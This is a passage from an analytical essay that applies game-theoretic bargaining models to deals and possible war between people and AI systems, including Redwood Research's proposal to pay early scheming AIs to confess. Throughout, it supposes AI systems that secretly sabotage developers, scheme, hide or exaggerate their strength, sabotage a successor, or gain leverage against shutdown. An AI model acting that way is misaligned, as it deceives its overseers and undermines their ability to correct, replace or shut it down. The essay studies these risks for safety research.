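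Small changes in design can reverse the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting. The same reasoning applies to the statement "both copies will defect," since a proof of it would make both copies defect.

These devices work best between simple programs that can read each other's full code. The behaviour of a modern AI system depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to use those numbers to prove that the system will keep a bargain. Each side would also have to check that the program it had read was the one making the decision. A company might refuse to show its system's inner workings to a rival that could copy them or look for weaknesses.

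People can't let others inspect their code, although they can publish laws and company rules that limit what they will do. Two AI systems may therefore be able to reach agreements that neither could reach with people.

Readable code doesn't guarantee a good bargain. Tennenholtz showed that programs that can read each other's code can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure alone, including very unequal ones. Two programs that always cheat are also an equilibrium.

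### Paying an AI to reveal its aims

Some AI safety researchers want to make deals with AI systems before those systems become dangerous. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers an AI that secretly works against its developers but has little chance of taking over. The developers would pay it to reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security holes it knows about. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees would spend it on the AI's behalf, provided the spending wasn't harmful.

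Such an AI has few good alternatives. Its developers will probably replace it soon, and its successor may have different goals. It could help a later AI take over and hope for a reward, but it can't negotiate with a system that doesn't exist yet, while people can make it an offer now.

The value of that offer depends on whether the AI believes it. Suppose that without a deal, people have a 70 percent chance of keeping control of the future, some later AI has a 29 percent chance of taking over, and the early AI has a 1 percent chance. The early AI's help would raise people's chance to 80 percent, and people promise it a share s of all future resources if they keep control.

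People gain from this deal if 0.8 × (1 − s) is more than 0.7, where s is the AI's share, so they will offer the AI up to 12.5 percent. If the AI values resources in proportion to how much it gets, and thinks people will hand over its share with probability q, it gains when 0.8 × q × s is more than 0.01.

| AI's confidence that people will pay | Smallest share worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25% |
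| 50% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |

If the AI is less than 10 percent confident that people will keep their side of the bargain, no share suits both sides, even though the AI's help would be very valuable. People can make up for some distrust by offering more, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous offer may be harder to believe.

An AI that wants less is much easier to satisfy. If it valued a thousandth of all resources half as much as having all of them, it would accept an offer of that thousandth even if it were only 2.5 percent confident of receiving it.

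AI systems have good reasons to doubt offers from people. According to *Being honest with AIs*, an AI is in a weak position to judge an offer because people control so much of what it remembers and perceives. Developers often test AI systems with invented scenarios, so a deal could be another test. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, says developers have an especially strong incentive to trick an AI into revealing that it is misaligned.

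The negotiation also favors the developers, because by default the AI forgets it afterwards while they keep everything they have learned. Once the AI has confessed, the developers gain nothing by paying it unless something else gives them a reason to.

The prospect of future deals could give developers a reason to keep their bargains with AI systems. Later systems may learn from their training data whether developers paid earlier ones, so a company that cheated one system could lose the cooperation of the next. This resembles repeated sales between the same two parties, except that the company deals with a different system each time and only the record of its past conduct carries over.

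But Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay in reserve until the world is stable and people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side of the bargain. By then people may no longer need help from misaligned systems, in which case the company could withhold payment without losing future help. The foundation is meant to solve this problem by taking control of the money at the start. The AI would then have to trust the trustees more than the company, though the law isn't designed to make trustees serve a client that isn't a legal person.

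Another approach is to choose deals that need less trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritising deals that both sides can complete and check soon. For example, a developer could pay for a security hole as soon as engineers confirm it. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission of misalignment and more for convincing evidence, since sceptics might not believe an admission alone.

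Paying for evidence could backfire. Transformer notes that an AI offered $5,000 for each proof of its past scheming might scheme more and save the proof. It might also refuse the offer. Salib points out that an AI that reveals its aims invites its developers to modify it or keep it out of use, so it may lose the chance to achieve those aims. The payment has to make up for that loss and for the risk that the money never arrives.

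Transformer also describes a proposal for developers to mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag that they would never use in a deceptive test. Developers would compensate AI systems they had deceived for safety research. The tag would become more believable each time a developer kept a promise made under it, but a single lie could destroy its credibility. A wider ban on lying to AI systems would build more trust but also rule out many current safety tests.

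Developers also have trouble trusting the AI, because they may not know which AI they have made a deal with. A promise from one conversation might not bind the thousands of other copies running at the same time. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal, so that every copy knows what it has agreed to. Knowing about the deal doesn't give the AI a reason to keep it. The delayed payment is meant to do that, because the AI gets its share only if people stay in control and later find that it kept its word.

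## Shifts in power and the temptation to strike first

The bargains described so far assume that both sides are as strong when they have to keep a promise as they were when they made it. But AI systems are improving quickly, so people who make a deal with one today may later face a much stronger one that wants a larger share. If they expect this, they may prefer to attack while they can still win. Political scientists call this a preventive attack. It can happen even when both sides are rational, know each other's strength and would be better off at peace.

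### Why fighting is a puzzle

The earlier example of dividing $100 showed that the cost of fighting leaves room for a deal both sides prefer. Fearon and Powell therefore use the bargaining model of war to ask why wars happen at all. Suppose a war over 100 units of resources would destroy 20 and leave the winner with 80. If each side is equally likely to win, each can expect an average of 40 from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them between 40 and 60.

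More generally, if a side wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the resources, the limits on its share are:

least it will accept = p(1 − d)

most its opponent will concede = p(1 − d) + d

| Chance of winning | Value of fighting | Shares that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 | 64 to 84 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 20% | 16 | 16 to 36 |

The bargaining range is 20 units wide in every row because peace saves 20 units. A change in strength moves the range but doesn't close it.

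For this reason, Fearon finds the usual explanation of preventive war incomplete. According to that explanation, a declining state attacks because it fears that a rising one will attack later. But the rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it could offer concessions, now and later, that would leave both states better off than war would. A full explanation has to show why the declining state wouldn't rely on that offer.

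### A promise the stronger side won't keep

Suppose two sides have 100 units to divide in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides the division in both periods and leaves the winner with 80 units in each, or 160 in total. The declining side would win a war in the first period with probability 0.8, but only with probability 0.2 in the second. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 160, or 128 units, to the declining side.

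The rising side can try to prevent an attack by giving up everything in the first period, which is worth 100. But in the second period it will be strong enough to set the terms, and it will offer only 16, which is all the declining side could expect from fighting then. Peace is worth at most 116 to the declining side, so it attacks.

| | Declining side gets | Rising side gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
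| War now | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| Peace, with 100 now and 16 later | 116 | 84 | 200 |
| Peace, with 100 now and 30 later | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Both sides prefer the last row to war, but they face a commitment problem. Once the second period arrives, the rising side has no reason to hand over 30 when 16 is enough.

The result depends partly on who sets the terms in the second period. If the declining side could make a final offer then, it could keep 36, because its rival would get only 64 by fighting. Peace would be worth 136 to the declining side, so it wouldn't attack. It needs at least 28 in the second period to prefer peace, so splitting the range from 16 to 36 evenly wouldn't be enough, because it would get only 26.

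With a larger shift in power, favourable terms can't prevent war either. Powell examines a version of Fearon's model that continues indefinitely. The declining side makes every offer, so it always gets the best share its rival will concede. Its chance of winning falls once, by an amount Δ, and then stays the same. If both sides are very patient, the first period hardly matters, and the declining side attacks when:

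Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is how much the declining party loses in each later period because it has become weaker, and the right side is how much war destroys.

| Share that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 |
| 20% | more than 25 |
| One third | more than 50 |
| 50% or more | no fall is large enough |

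A preventive attack is therefore most tempting when it would do little damage. An AI company might lose very little by shutting down a weak misaligned system, which makes a promise to leave the system running hard to believe. Much larger shifts in power between states have passed without war. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, even though it could expect to lose that advantage.

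### Slow changes and sudden ones

The same total shift can be harmless if it happens slowly. Suppose there are four periods instead of two, a war settles all remaining periods, and the declining side's chance of winning falls in steps from 80 percent to 20 percent.

| Period | Chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Payment that keeps the peace this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 256 | 88 |
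| 2 | 70% | 168 | 88 |
| 3 | 50% | 80 | 64 |
| 4 | 20% | 16 | 16 |

In the first period, the declining side can take 88 and still expect 168 from the remaining three periods, for a total of 256, the same as it would get by fighting. It never needs more than 100 in a single period, so the rising side can always offer enough to keep the peace. But if the declining side's chance of winning fell to 20 percent straight after the first period, the later periods would be worth only 48 to it. Even if it took 100 in the first period, peace would give it at most 148, so it would attack.

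Another danger arises when the side that attacks first is more likely to win. Suppose two equal sides again dispute 100 units and war destroys 20, but whoever strikes first wins 70 percent of the time. Striking first is worth 56 units on average (70 percent of the remaining 80), so each side needs at least 56 to hold back, and 100 units can't give both that much. This is true even though both would prefer an even split to a war in which neither had the advantage of striking first. When war destroys 20 units, no split removes the temptation for both sides once the first striker's chance of winning exceeds 62.5 percent. Political scientists call such an attack pre-emptive, and Powell treats it as another commitment problem.

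Powell also describes how the burden of staying armed can give a side reason to attack even when the balance of power isn't changing. Suppose two equally strong sides have 100 units of resources between them each period, and each spends 15 on defence. Peace leaves 70 units to share, or 35 each. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources but leave the winner with no rival to arm against, each side would have an even chance of getting 80 units a period. Fighting would then be worth an average of 40 a period to each side, which is more than the 35 it would get by staying armed and at peace indefinitely.

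### Whether trade removes the danger

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI's growing power could tempt people to attack it early. They call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Athens' growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta. They think the trap would undermine a promise that only protected AI systems from harm. But they argue that contract rights avoid it, because trade creates new value while the trap concerns how existing value is divided.

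To test this claim, suppose that peace in the two-period example also allows trade worth g units in each period, and that war would end this trade. The rising side can now offer 100 + g in the first period. In the second period it still needs to offer only 16, so it keeps that period's gain from trade for itself. Peace is therefore worth at most 116 + g to the declining side, which attacks unless g is at least 12.

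With g at 10, peace and trade produce 220 units in total and war leaves 160, yet the declining side still attacks. The gain from trade therefore has to be large enough to prevent the attack. Even without trade, peace produced more in total than war, so the extra value from trade doesn't by itself make the later promise believable.

If war destroys little, trade has to provide much more. Suppose people are 99 percent sure of winning now, war would destroy only 5 percent of resources, and their chance of winning later would still fall to 20 percent. Fighting now is worth about 188 to them and peace without trade is worth 119, so g has to be at least 69.

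A long future doesn't necessarily prevent an attack either. In the indefinite version of Powell's model, trade adds to what war would destroy, so a patient declining side attacks when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d + g, where g is now a fraction of the resources in each period. If a side's power will fall from 80 to 20 percent and war would destroy a fifth of resources, preventing an attack requires trade worth 28 units per period instead of 12. The declining side would also have to receive all of that gain. Salib and Goldstein's trading model doesn't include this problem because each side's payoff from attacking stays the same throughout.

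The best defence of their proposal is that property people already hold can be safer than property the AI promises them. Suppose the parties agree that people will have 30 units in the second period. If the AI holds the units and owes them to people, it can refuse to hand them over, and people could get something only by starting a war, from which they would expect 16. If people already hold the units, the AI would have to start the war. It would expect 64 from fighting but can keep 70 in peace, so it has no reason to attack. Payment in advance, or secure ownership of assets that will stay valuable, can therefore work when a promise would not. But an AI with a 95 percent chance of winning could expect 76 from a war and would take the property.

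### Why AI could make these failures more likely

Goldstein develops the less hopeful side of this argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AI systems with goals that conflict with people's, the ability to plan around other agents' decisions, and roughly human-level power. They could fight a guerrilla war inside existing countries without having a government of their own. He leaves out vastly stronger systems, which would lose almost nothing in a conflict with people.

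Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power:

- Training with more data and computing power improves AI systems in a fairly predictable way, and companies have a financial incentive to keep adding both.
- Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as systems grow, so that a model can do a task that slightly smaller models couldn't do at all.
- AI systems may help to build better AI systems, which could speed up each later round of improvement.

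Goldstein thinks sudden gains in power may be the most dangerous. He cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational opponents can still bargain reliably when power shifts continuously, as in the four-period example. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who suggests that leaders judge how far a rival will rise by how fast it is rising. A fast rise also gives them less time to find allies or reach an agreement with the rival. Goldstein includes Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor among his examples of attempts to prevent a sudden shift.

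It is less certain how AI capability translates into military power. Goldstein notes that nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. A sudden gain in programming skill might greatly raise an AI's odds of winning if it made a cyberattack possible, or barely change them if people still controlled its electricity. People also have more influence over an AI than Sparta had over Athens, because they decide how much computing power to give it.

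Some possible bargains would shift power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself, which would strengthen its position in the next negotiation, and an off-switch that people control, which would weaken it. He compares such disputes to the 1967 conflict over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift power somewhat. But the four-period example suggests that small, verifiable steps with a payment at each one might work, if no single step made the AI much stronger.

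### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also worries that people and AI systems would struggle to keep a war limited. He illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. The first number in each pair is the payoff to the side whose choices label the rows.

| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
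| Fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

This is another assurance game, in which each side will limit the war only if it is at least 50 percent sure that the other will too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that focal points can provide that confidence. A focal point is an option that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. For example, if several players can win a prize by silently picking the same positive number, they tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point for limiting the fighting.

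Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. A state may spare its enemy's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities, no territory and no clear equivalent of civilians, and biological weapons wouldn't harm it. Its data centres may be in human cities, so it could be hard for people to attack the AI without hurting each other.

However, missing focal points are mainly a reason to expect a war to escalate once it has begun. In the bargaining model, the prospect of a more destructive war makes peace easier to arrange. If war destroyed 40 percent of resources instead of 20 percent in the two-period example, fighting now would be worth 96 to the declining side, so it would accept the 100 on offer in the first period. Missing focal points could therefore make war between people and AI systems less likely to start but much worse if it did.

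### Goldstein's remedies

To limit power shifts, Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. A cap doesn't have to stop progress. In the two-period example, the declining side prefers peace as long as its later chance of winning stays at 35 percent or more, because 35 percent of 80 is 28. But people would have to measure capability well enough to enforce the cap, and companies and governments would have to trust one another to keep to it.

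The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligent AI. It argues that war is a significant risk before any state succeeds, mainly because of commitment problems. A state that expected its rival to win the race could promise to accept the result, but it might do better by attacking first.

Goldstein proposes creating focal points by clearly separating military AI systems from civilian ones, and perhaps by giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also borrows a Cold War idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, in which each side publishes a "price list" in advance. The list might match each human city with a computing centre that people would destroy if AI systems destroyed the city. These measures could help contain a war. But a territory with its own power stations would make AI systems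 harder to shut down, so creating one could cause the kind of power shift Goldstein wants to prevent.

Goldstein also recommends trade, and refers to his work with Salib on contract and property rights. In this later paper, trade is one of several remedies, along with caps on capability and a place for AI systems in democratic politics. He cites research suggesting that a rising power may be less eager to change existing terms when it trades productively with its rival. That research concerns the rising side's motives, but in the two-period example the declining side attacks.

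### Whether trade has prevented wars between people

In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), John Oneal and Bruce Russett compared pairs of countries year by year from 1885 to 1992 and found that pairs that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, were less likely to have military disputes. Democracy and shared membership of international organisations also went with fewer disputes.

Such a comparison can't easily separate cause from effect, because companies avoid trading with countries that their own country may soon fight. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig tried to deal with this problem in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), using data on military conflicts from 1950 to 2000. They found that trade between two countries made conflict between them less likely, but that greater trade with the rest of the world made it more likely. They argue that a country with many other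 partners loses less by fighting one of them.

Suppose people and an AI gain 12 units a period from trading with each other, but the AI could replace 10 of those units by trading with other AI systems. The two sides would then lose only 2 units of trade by going to war, far less than the 12 needed to prevent an attack in the two-period example. A world in which AI systems trade extensively with one another could therefore be more dangerous for people, even if it is richer, than one in which each AI depends on human partners.

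*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013), a study of Indian towns that Salib and Goldstein cite, suggests that trade helps most when one group has advantages the other can't easily copy and both share the gains. It compared towns that had been medieval trading ports with other towns. In the ports, Muslims had such advantages over Hindus in overseas shipping, and the two groups developed institutions for sharing the gains. Between 1850 and 1950, the former ports were five times less prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims, even though their populations were more mixed. They were still half as prone between 1950 and 1995, long after Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the sea trade.

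Jha found that institutions built around trade can keep the peace after the original trade has declined. That supports giving AI systems a place in markets early, while people still have much to sell them. But those institutions developed because each group provided services that the other couldn't replace, and an AI might learn to do the human work it had been buying. The people in the ports also passed on their customs and occupations over many generations, while a developer can replace an AI system within months.

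In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Moses Shayo reported the experiment in which trading stocks made Israelis more likely to vote for peace. Before the 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of countries. The participants couldn't gain financially by voting a particular way, and Jha and Shayo concluded that trading had made them more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

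Owning shares in businesses that depend on AI partners might likewise make people more reluctant to support an attack on those partners, which would make human promises easier to believe. The experiment gives no reason to expect a similar change in an AI. A system that had already calculated how much it would lose in a conflict would learn nothing new by owning shares.

### Trade before the First World War

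The First World War is the best-known case in which extensive trade failed to prevent a war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect than the trade they have now. In his account, German leaders feared that rival powers would restrict their access to markets and raw materials, so high current trade gave them little reason for restraint.

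Goldstein notes that some scholars argue Germany went to war to stop Russia from gaining relative power. Russia was due to complete its army reforms and modernise its railways by 1917. On this account, Germany resembles the declining side in the two-period example, because its trade was valuable but not valuable enough to keep it from going to war.

One war can't settle which explanation is right. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary but not sufficient for war, and he compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Some earlier crises involved similar pressures and ended peacefully. This war does show that heavy trade doesn't guarantee peace.

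Copeland's argument implies that trade might not prevent a first strike by either side. If AI systems gradually take over the work they now need from people, their power will rise while the expected gains from trade fall. People would then have the strongest reason to attack early when they had the least to lose from ending trade. An AI that expected people to cut off its supply of chips would have a similar motive to strike first, even if it were buying plenty of chips at the time.

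### Replacing one AI with another

The same reasoning applies to two AI systems with different goals. Suppose an older system runs a company's computers and expects a more capable one to take over next year. The older system is the declining side, and it might sabotage its successor if it expected to get nothing after the handover. If the successor doesn't exist yet, it can't offer concessions, so the company would have to offer them on its behalf.

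If both systems already exist, they may be able to use readable code to make the promise credible. In the two-period example, the rising system could rewrite its own program to hand over 30 units in the second period, even though 16 would be enough. It would gain from this, since peace on those terms is worth 70 to it in the second period alone, while war now is worth only 32 in total. But the declining system would also need to know that the change would survive later upgrades and that no unmodified copy could take over.

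## Failure to agree on the shares

The fifth premise is that the two sides can agree on terms. Even if both gain from trade, have no wish to fight and would keep their word, they still have to settle the price. In the example of hamburgers and cat videos, the human wants a price near four hamburgers and the AI wants a price near one. If both hold out for a better price, there may be no sale.

Holding out is most tempting when neither side knows the other's limit. The AI would trade up to four hamburgers for a video, but it can claim that two is its limit, and the human may have no way to check.

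### Sales lost to haggling

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that this problem has no general solution. In its model, a seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but only the range of values it could have for the other. If the two ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure can ensure a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The result covers every procedure, including haggling and sealed bids, as long as both sides can walk away and no outsider pays them to agree.

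Buyers and sellers can usually gain by lying slightly about what a good is worth to them. Suppose a broker asks both sides for their true values and sets the price halfway between their answers. A seller who slightly overstates their cost gets a slightly higher price on almost every sale, and loses only the sales that would have earned them almost nothing. The buyer has the same reason to understate their value. When both do this, some sales that would have benefited both don't happen.

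In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium:

seller's price = 2/3 × cost + 1/4

buyer's price = 2/3 × value + 1/12

| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Result |
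|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Sale at 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.55 | Sale at 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 | No sale |

With these pricing rules, the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4, so the last pair didn't trade, even though they could have shared a gain of 0.2. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure produces a larger average gain in this example.

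Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, give the size of the loss. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be 1/6. The best achievable scheme yields 9/64, or about 84 percent of the possible gain. It loses 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the sales with the smallest gains. A fixed price of 1/2, which each side can only accept or refuse, yields 75 percent but gives nobody a reason to lie. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to pay the traders at least 1/6 on average, as much as they would gain from all those sales.

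Other ranges and probabilities give different losses. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best scheme always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Secret values can therefore waste much of the gain from trade, but not all of it if the two sides use a good procedure. No gains have to be lost when both sides know that the buyer values the object more than the seller possibly could. Any price between the two ranges then works, so large and obvious gains are the easiest to realise.

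### Bluffing about strength

A lost sale leaves both sides where they started, but if the outside option is war, the incentive to mislead can cause much more harm. *Causes of War*, a survey by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), distinguishes between secrets about how much a side would suffer in a war and secrets about how likely it is to win.

Suppose people and an AI dispute 100 units, and each has an even chance of winning all of them in a war. Fighting would use up 10 units of people's resources and either 5 or 35 of the AI's, with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. The AI therefore expects to gain either 45 or 15 from fighting. If people can make one final offer, offering 45 ensures peace and leaves them with 55. Offering 15 leaves them with 85 if the AI accepts and an average of 40 if it fights, for an average of 62.5 overall. People therefore do better on average by offering 15,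 even though this leads to war half the time.

A mediator could prevent this war by proposing an even split. Both sides would accept, because each would expect less than 50 from fighting, whatever its costs.

Secrets about strength are harder to deal with. Suppose each side loses 10 if they fight, whoever wins, and the AI's chance of winning is either 20 or 80 percent. Only the AI knows which, and people think the two are equally likely. A strong AI expects 70 from fighting, so it won't accept less. But if people give 70 to any AI that claims to be strong, a weak one will make the same claim, and people will always be left with 30. They would do better by attacking, which would give them 40 on average, because they would win half the time and lose 10 in the fight.

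Claiming to be strong has to carry some risk, or weak AIs will bluff. For example, an AI that admits it is weak could get 40 for certain, while one that claims to be strong gets 70 half the time and has to fight the other half. A weak AI would also average 40 by bluffing, so it may as well tell the truth. But a strong AI has to fight half the time, so there is a war in a quarter of all cases. According to Baliga and Sjöström's formula, no procedure can make war less likely with these numbers, even if both sides can sign a treaty that neither can break.

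The problem shrinks as people become less uncertain about the AI's strength. In each row of the next table the AI's average chance of winning is 50 percent, so people always expect 40 from attacking.

| AI's chance of winning, if weak or strong | Share a strong AI needs | Share left for people | Can a deal guarantee peace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 80% | 70 | 30 | No |
| 30% or 70% | 60 | 40 | Only just |
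| 40% or 60% | 50 | 50 | Yes |

### Judging the strength of an AI

Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war. Test scores are hard to turn into odds of victory, and he points out that no such war has happened, so neither side has a record to learn from. The fighting might be over information or control of the internet rather than land. An AI's reasoning is also hard to read, because its plans come from training and its designers never write them down. It may behave differently in a war than it did in tests, and it will make decisions much faster than people can.

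These reasons show that strength is hard to estimate, but both sides might find it equally hard and reach the same estimate. Goldstein considers this objection and gives further reasons to expect their estimates to differ. AI systems and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People may also be overconfident, especially if they think of AI systems as obedient tools and can't imagine losing to one. The less anyone knows about an AI's abilities, the more a bluff may achieve.

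Suppose people think they have an 80 percent chance of winning a fight, while the AI thinks its own chance is 60 percent. If fighting would use up 10 units of each side's resources, people want at least 70 of the 100 units in dispute and the AI wants at least 50, so no split satisfies both. With these losses from fighting, no deal is possible whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 percent.

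An AI might also pretend to be weaker than it is. Baliga and Sjöström note that enemies can exploit an unarmed country, while a well-armed one may look like a threat. Similarly, an AI that wants a larger share has a reason to exaggerate its strength, but one that fears a preventive attack has a reason to hide it. People therefore can't take a test result at face value, whether it shows strength or weakness.

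Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, research into reading AI systems' reasoning, and war games. These could help without revealing an AI's exact strength. In the example above, narrowing the range from 20–80 percent to 40–60 percent is enough to make peace possible. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse evidence as people do. That could bring their estimates closer together, but it would make matters worse if the systems also learned people's overconfidence.

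### Demands that can't both be met

Bargaining can fail even when neither side has a secret. Schelling observed that if a buyer and seller know each other's limits, the first to make a firm offer gets the better deal, because the other does better by accepting than by refusing. But suppose they bargain by letter, and signing an offer commits its author immediately. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are committed to incompatible terms and there is no sale.

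Suppose two equally strong agents hold 50 units each, and a war for all 100 would use up 10 units from each side. Each expects 40 from fighting, so each would give up 10 units to avoid a war. An agent that commits to taking 60 will therefore get 60, as long as the other hasn't also made a commitment. If both commit to taking 60 before either learns what the other has done, their demands add up to 120 and they fight.

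Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which agents knowingly take this risk. Suppose an attempt to commit costs almost nothing and succeeds half the time. The table shows an agent's average payoff.

| | Other agent tries to commit | Other agent doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to commit | 47.5 | 55 |
| Agent doesn't try | 45 | 50 |

Each agent does better by trying, whatever the other does, so both try. A quarter of the time, both attempts succeed and there is a war. This is another prisoner's dilemma, since both would prefer that neither tried.

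A more destructive war makes the temptation to commit stronger. If each agent would lose 30 by fighting, each would accept as little as 20 to avoid it, so a successful commitment could win 80. An agent whose rival tries to commit would then gain 7.5 by trying too, instead of 2.5. When agents lose a significant amount just by trying to commit, this stronger temptation can make war more likely. In the earlier examples of shifting power, by contrast, a more destructive war made peace easier to arrange.

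Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. The French and British governments both sent expeditions and built forts to claim the area, without intending to start a war. Then decisions by local commanders led to a clash between their forces, and neither government felt able to back down.

### Racing to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI systems could be especially prone to this failure. An agent that chooses actions only for their expected consequences will make a threat if it expects the other side to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless doing so would invite more threats later. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control much of what the other does. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away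 the steering wheel, but if both do this at once, they crash.

People find it hard to commit themselves permanently, but an AI might do so by changing its own code. It may also have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. Kokotajlo notes that brutal threats and damaging fights already happen among people, especially where no authority can stop them, although he isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

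Agents can end up at war even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it is unfair to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

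Standards for dividing gains can conflict. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units and get nothing without a deal. The first can use all 100, but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of what it could use, which is about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If each agent insists on the solution that favours it, the first demands about 67 units and the second demands 50, which is more than the 100 available, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

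The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, has published a more general model. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni 2026) divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, each agent can limit how it will bargain later, for example by committing never to accept less than half. The second begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to using. The programs then exchange demands and plans for what to do if they can't agree. If the demands are incompatible, both agents carry out those plans, which may mean fighting.

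These commitments can be conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other program will give in, and otherwise demands at least half. It could divide the resource equally with a program that also demands half, but it would fight one that demands 70 percent.

In the first phase, an agent can also prepare, or choose whether to find out what the other has committed to. Sometimes it may do better not to know. Suppose Alice is still working on a good bargaining program, and Bob is considering committing to a very high demand. Bob gains from this only if Alice learns of his commitment and gives way, so she can discourage him by refusing to look until she has made her own. But Bob can refuse to look too, and then both may commit without knowing what the other has done. Better communication alone therefore won't prevent a clash.

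DiGiovanni assumes that only two agents interact, that their commitments are completely credible and that neither has private information, but not that they reach an equilibrium. Demanding 60 is the best reply to an agent that will accept 40, but it is disastrous if the other agent also demands 60. To reach an equilibrium, each agent must correctly predict what the other will do, and being good at pursuing its goals doesn't guarantee that it can.

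### Whether smarter agents would avoid this

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee the disaster and make better commitments, because they have a reason to commit before they have finished thinking. A commitment influences only those who learn of it before making their own, so an agent that waits to become wiser risks letting another commit first. All the agents would be better off if everyone waited, but each gains by committing early. A very capable AI could therefore inherit a foolish commitment from a less capable version of itself or from the people who built it.

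Intelligence wouldn't get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem either, because the theorem already assumes that both traders bargain as well as possible. Intelligence may help a buyer guess the seller's limit, but it will also help the seller hide it.

The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster.

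A comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how this could work. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Instead of starting a war, each destroys anything the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a percent for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, so they destroy only 6 percent of the pie. The rule works much less well when their demands overlap more. If both had committed to 60 percent, each would get only 20 percent, half of what it could expect from fighting in the earlier example.

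### Proof and mediators

Verification could remove the secrets that cause some of these failures. If a buyer and seller could prove how much they value the good, they could trade whenever the buyer valued it more, at a price halfway between the two values. A buyer with a high value would prefer not to prove it, because it would then pay more. But if the seller knows the buyer could prove its value, it can treat a refusal as a sign of a high value, which gives buyers with lower values a reason to disclose them.

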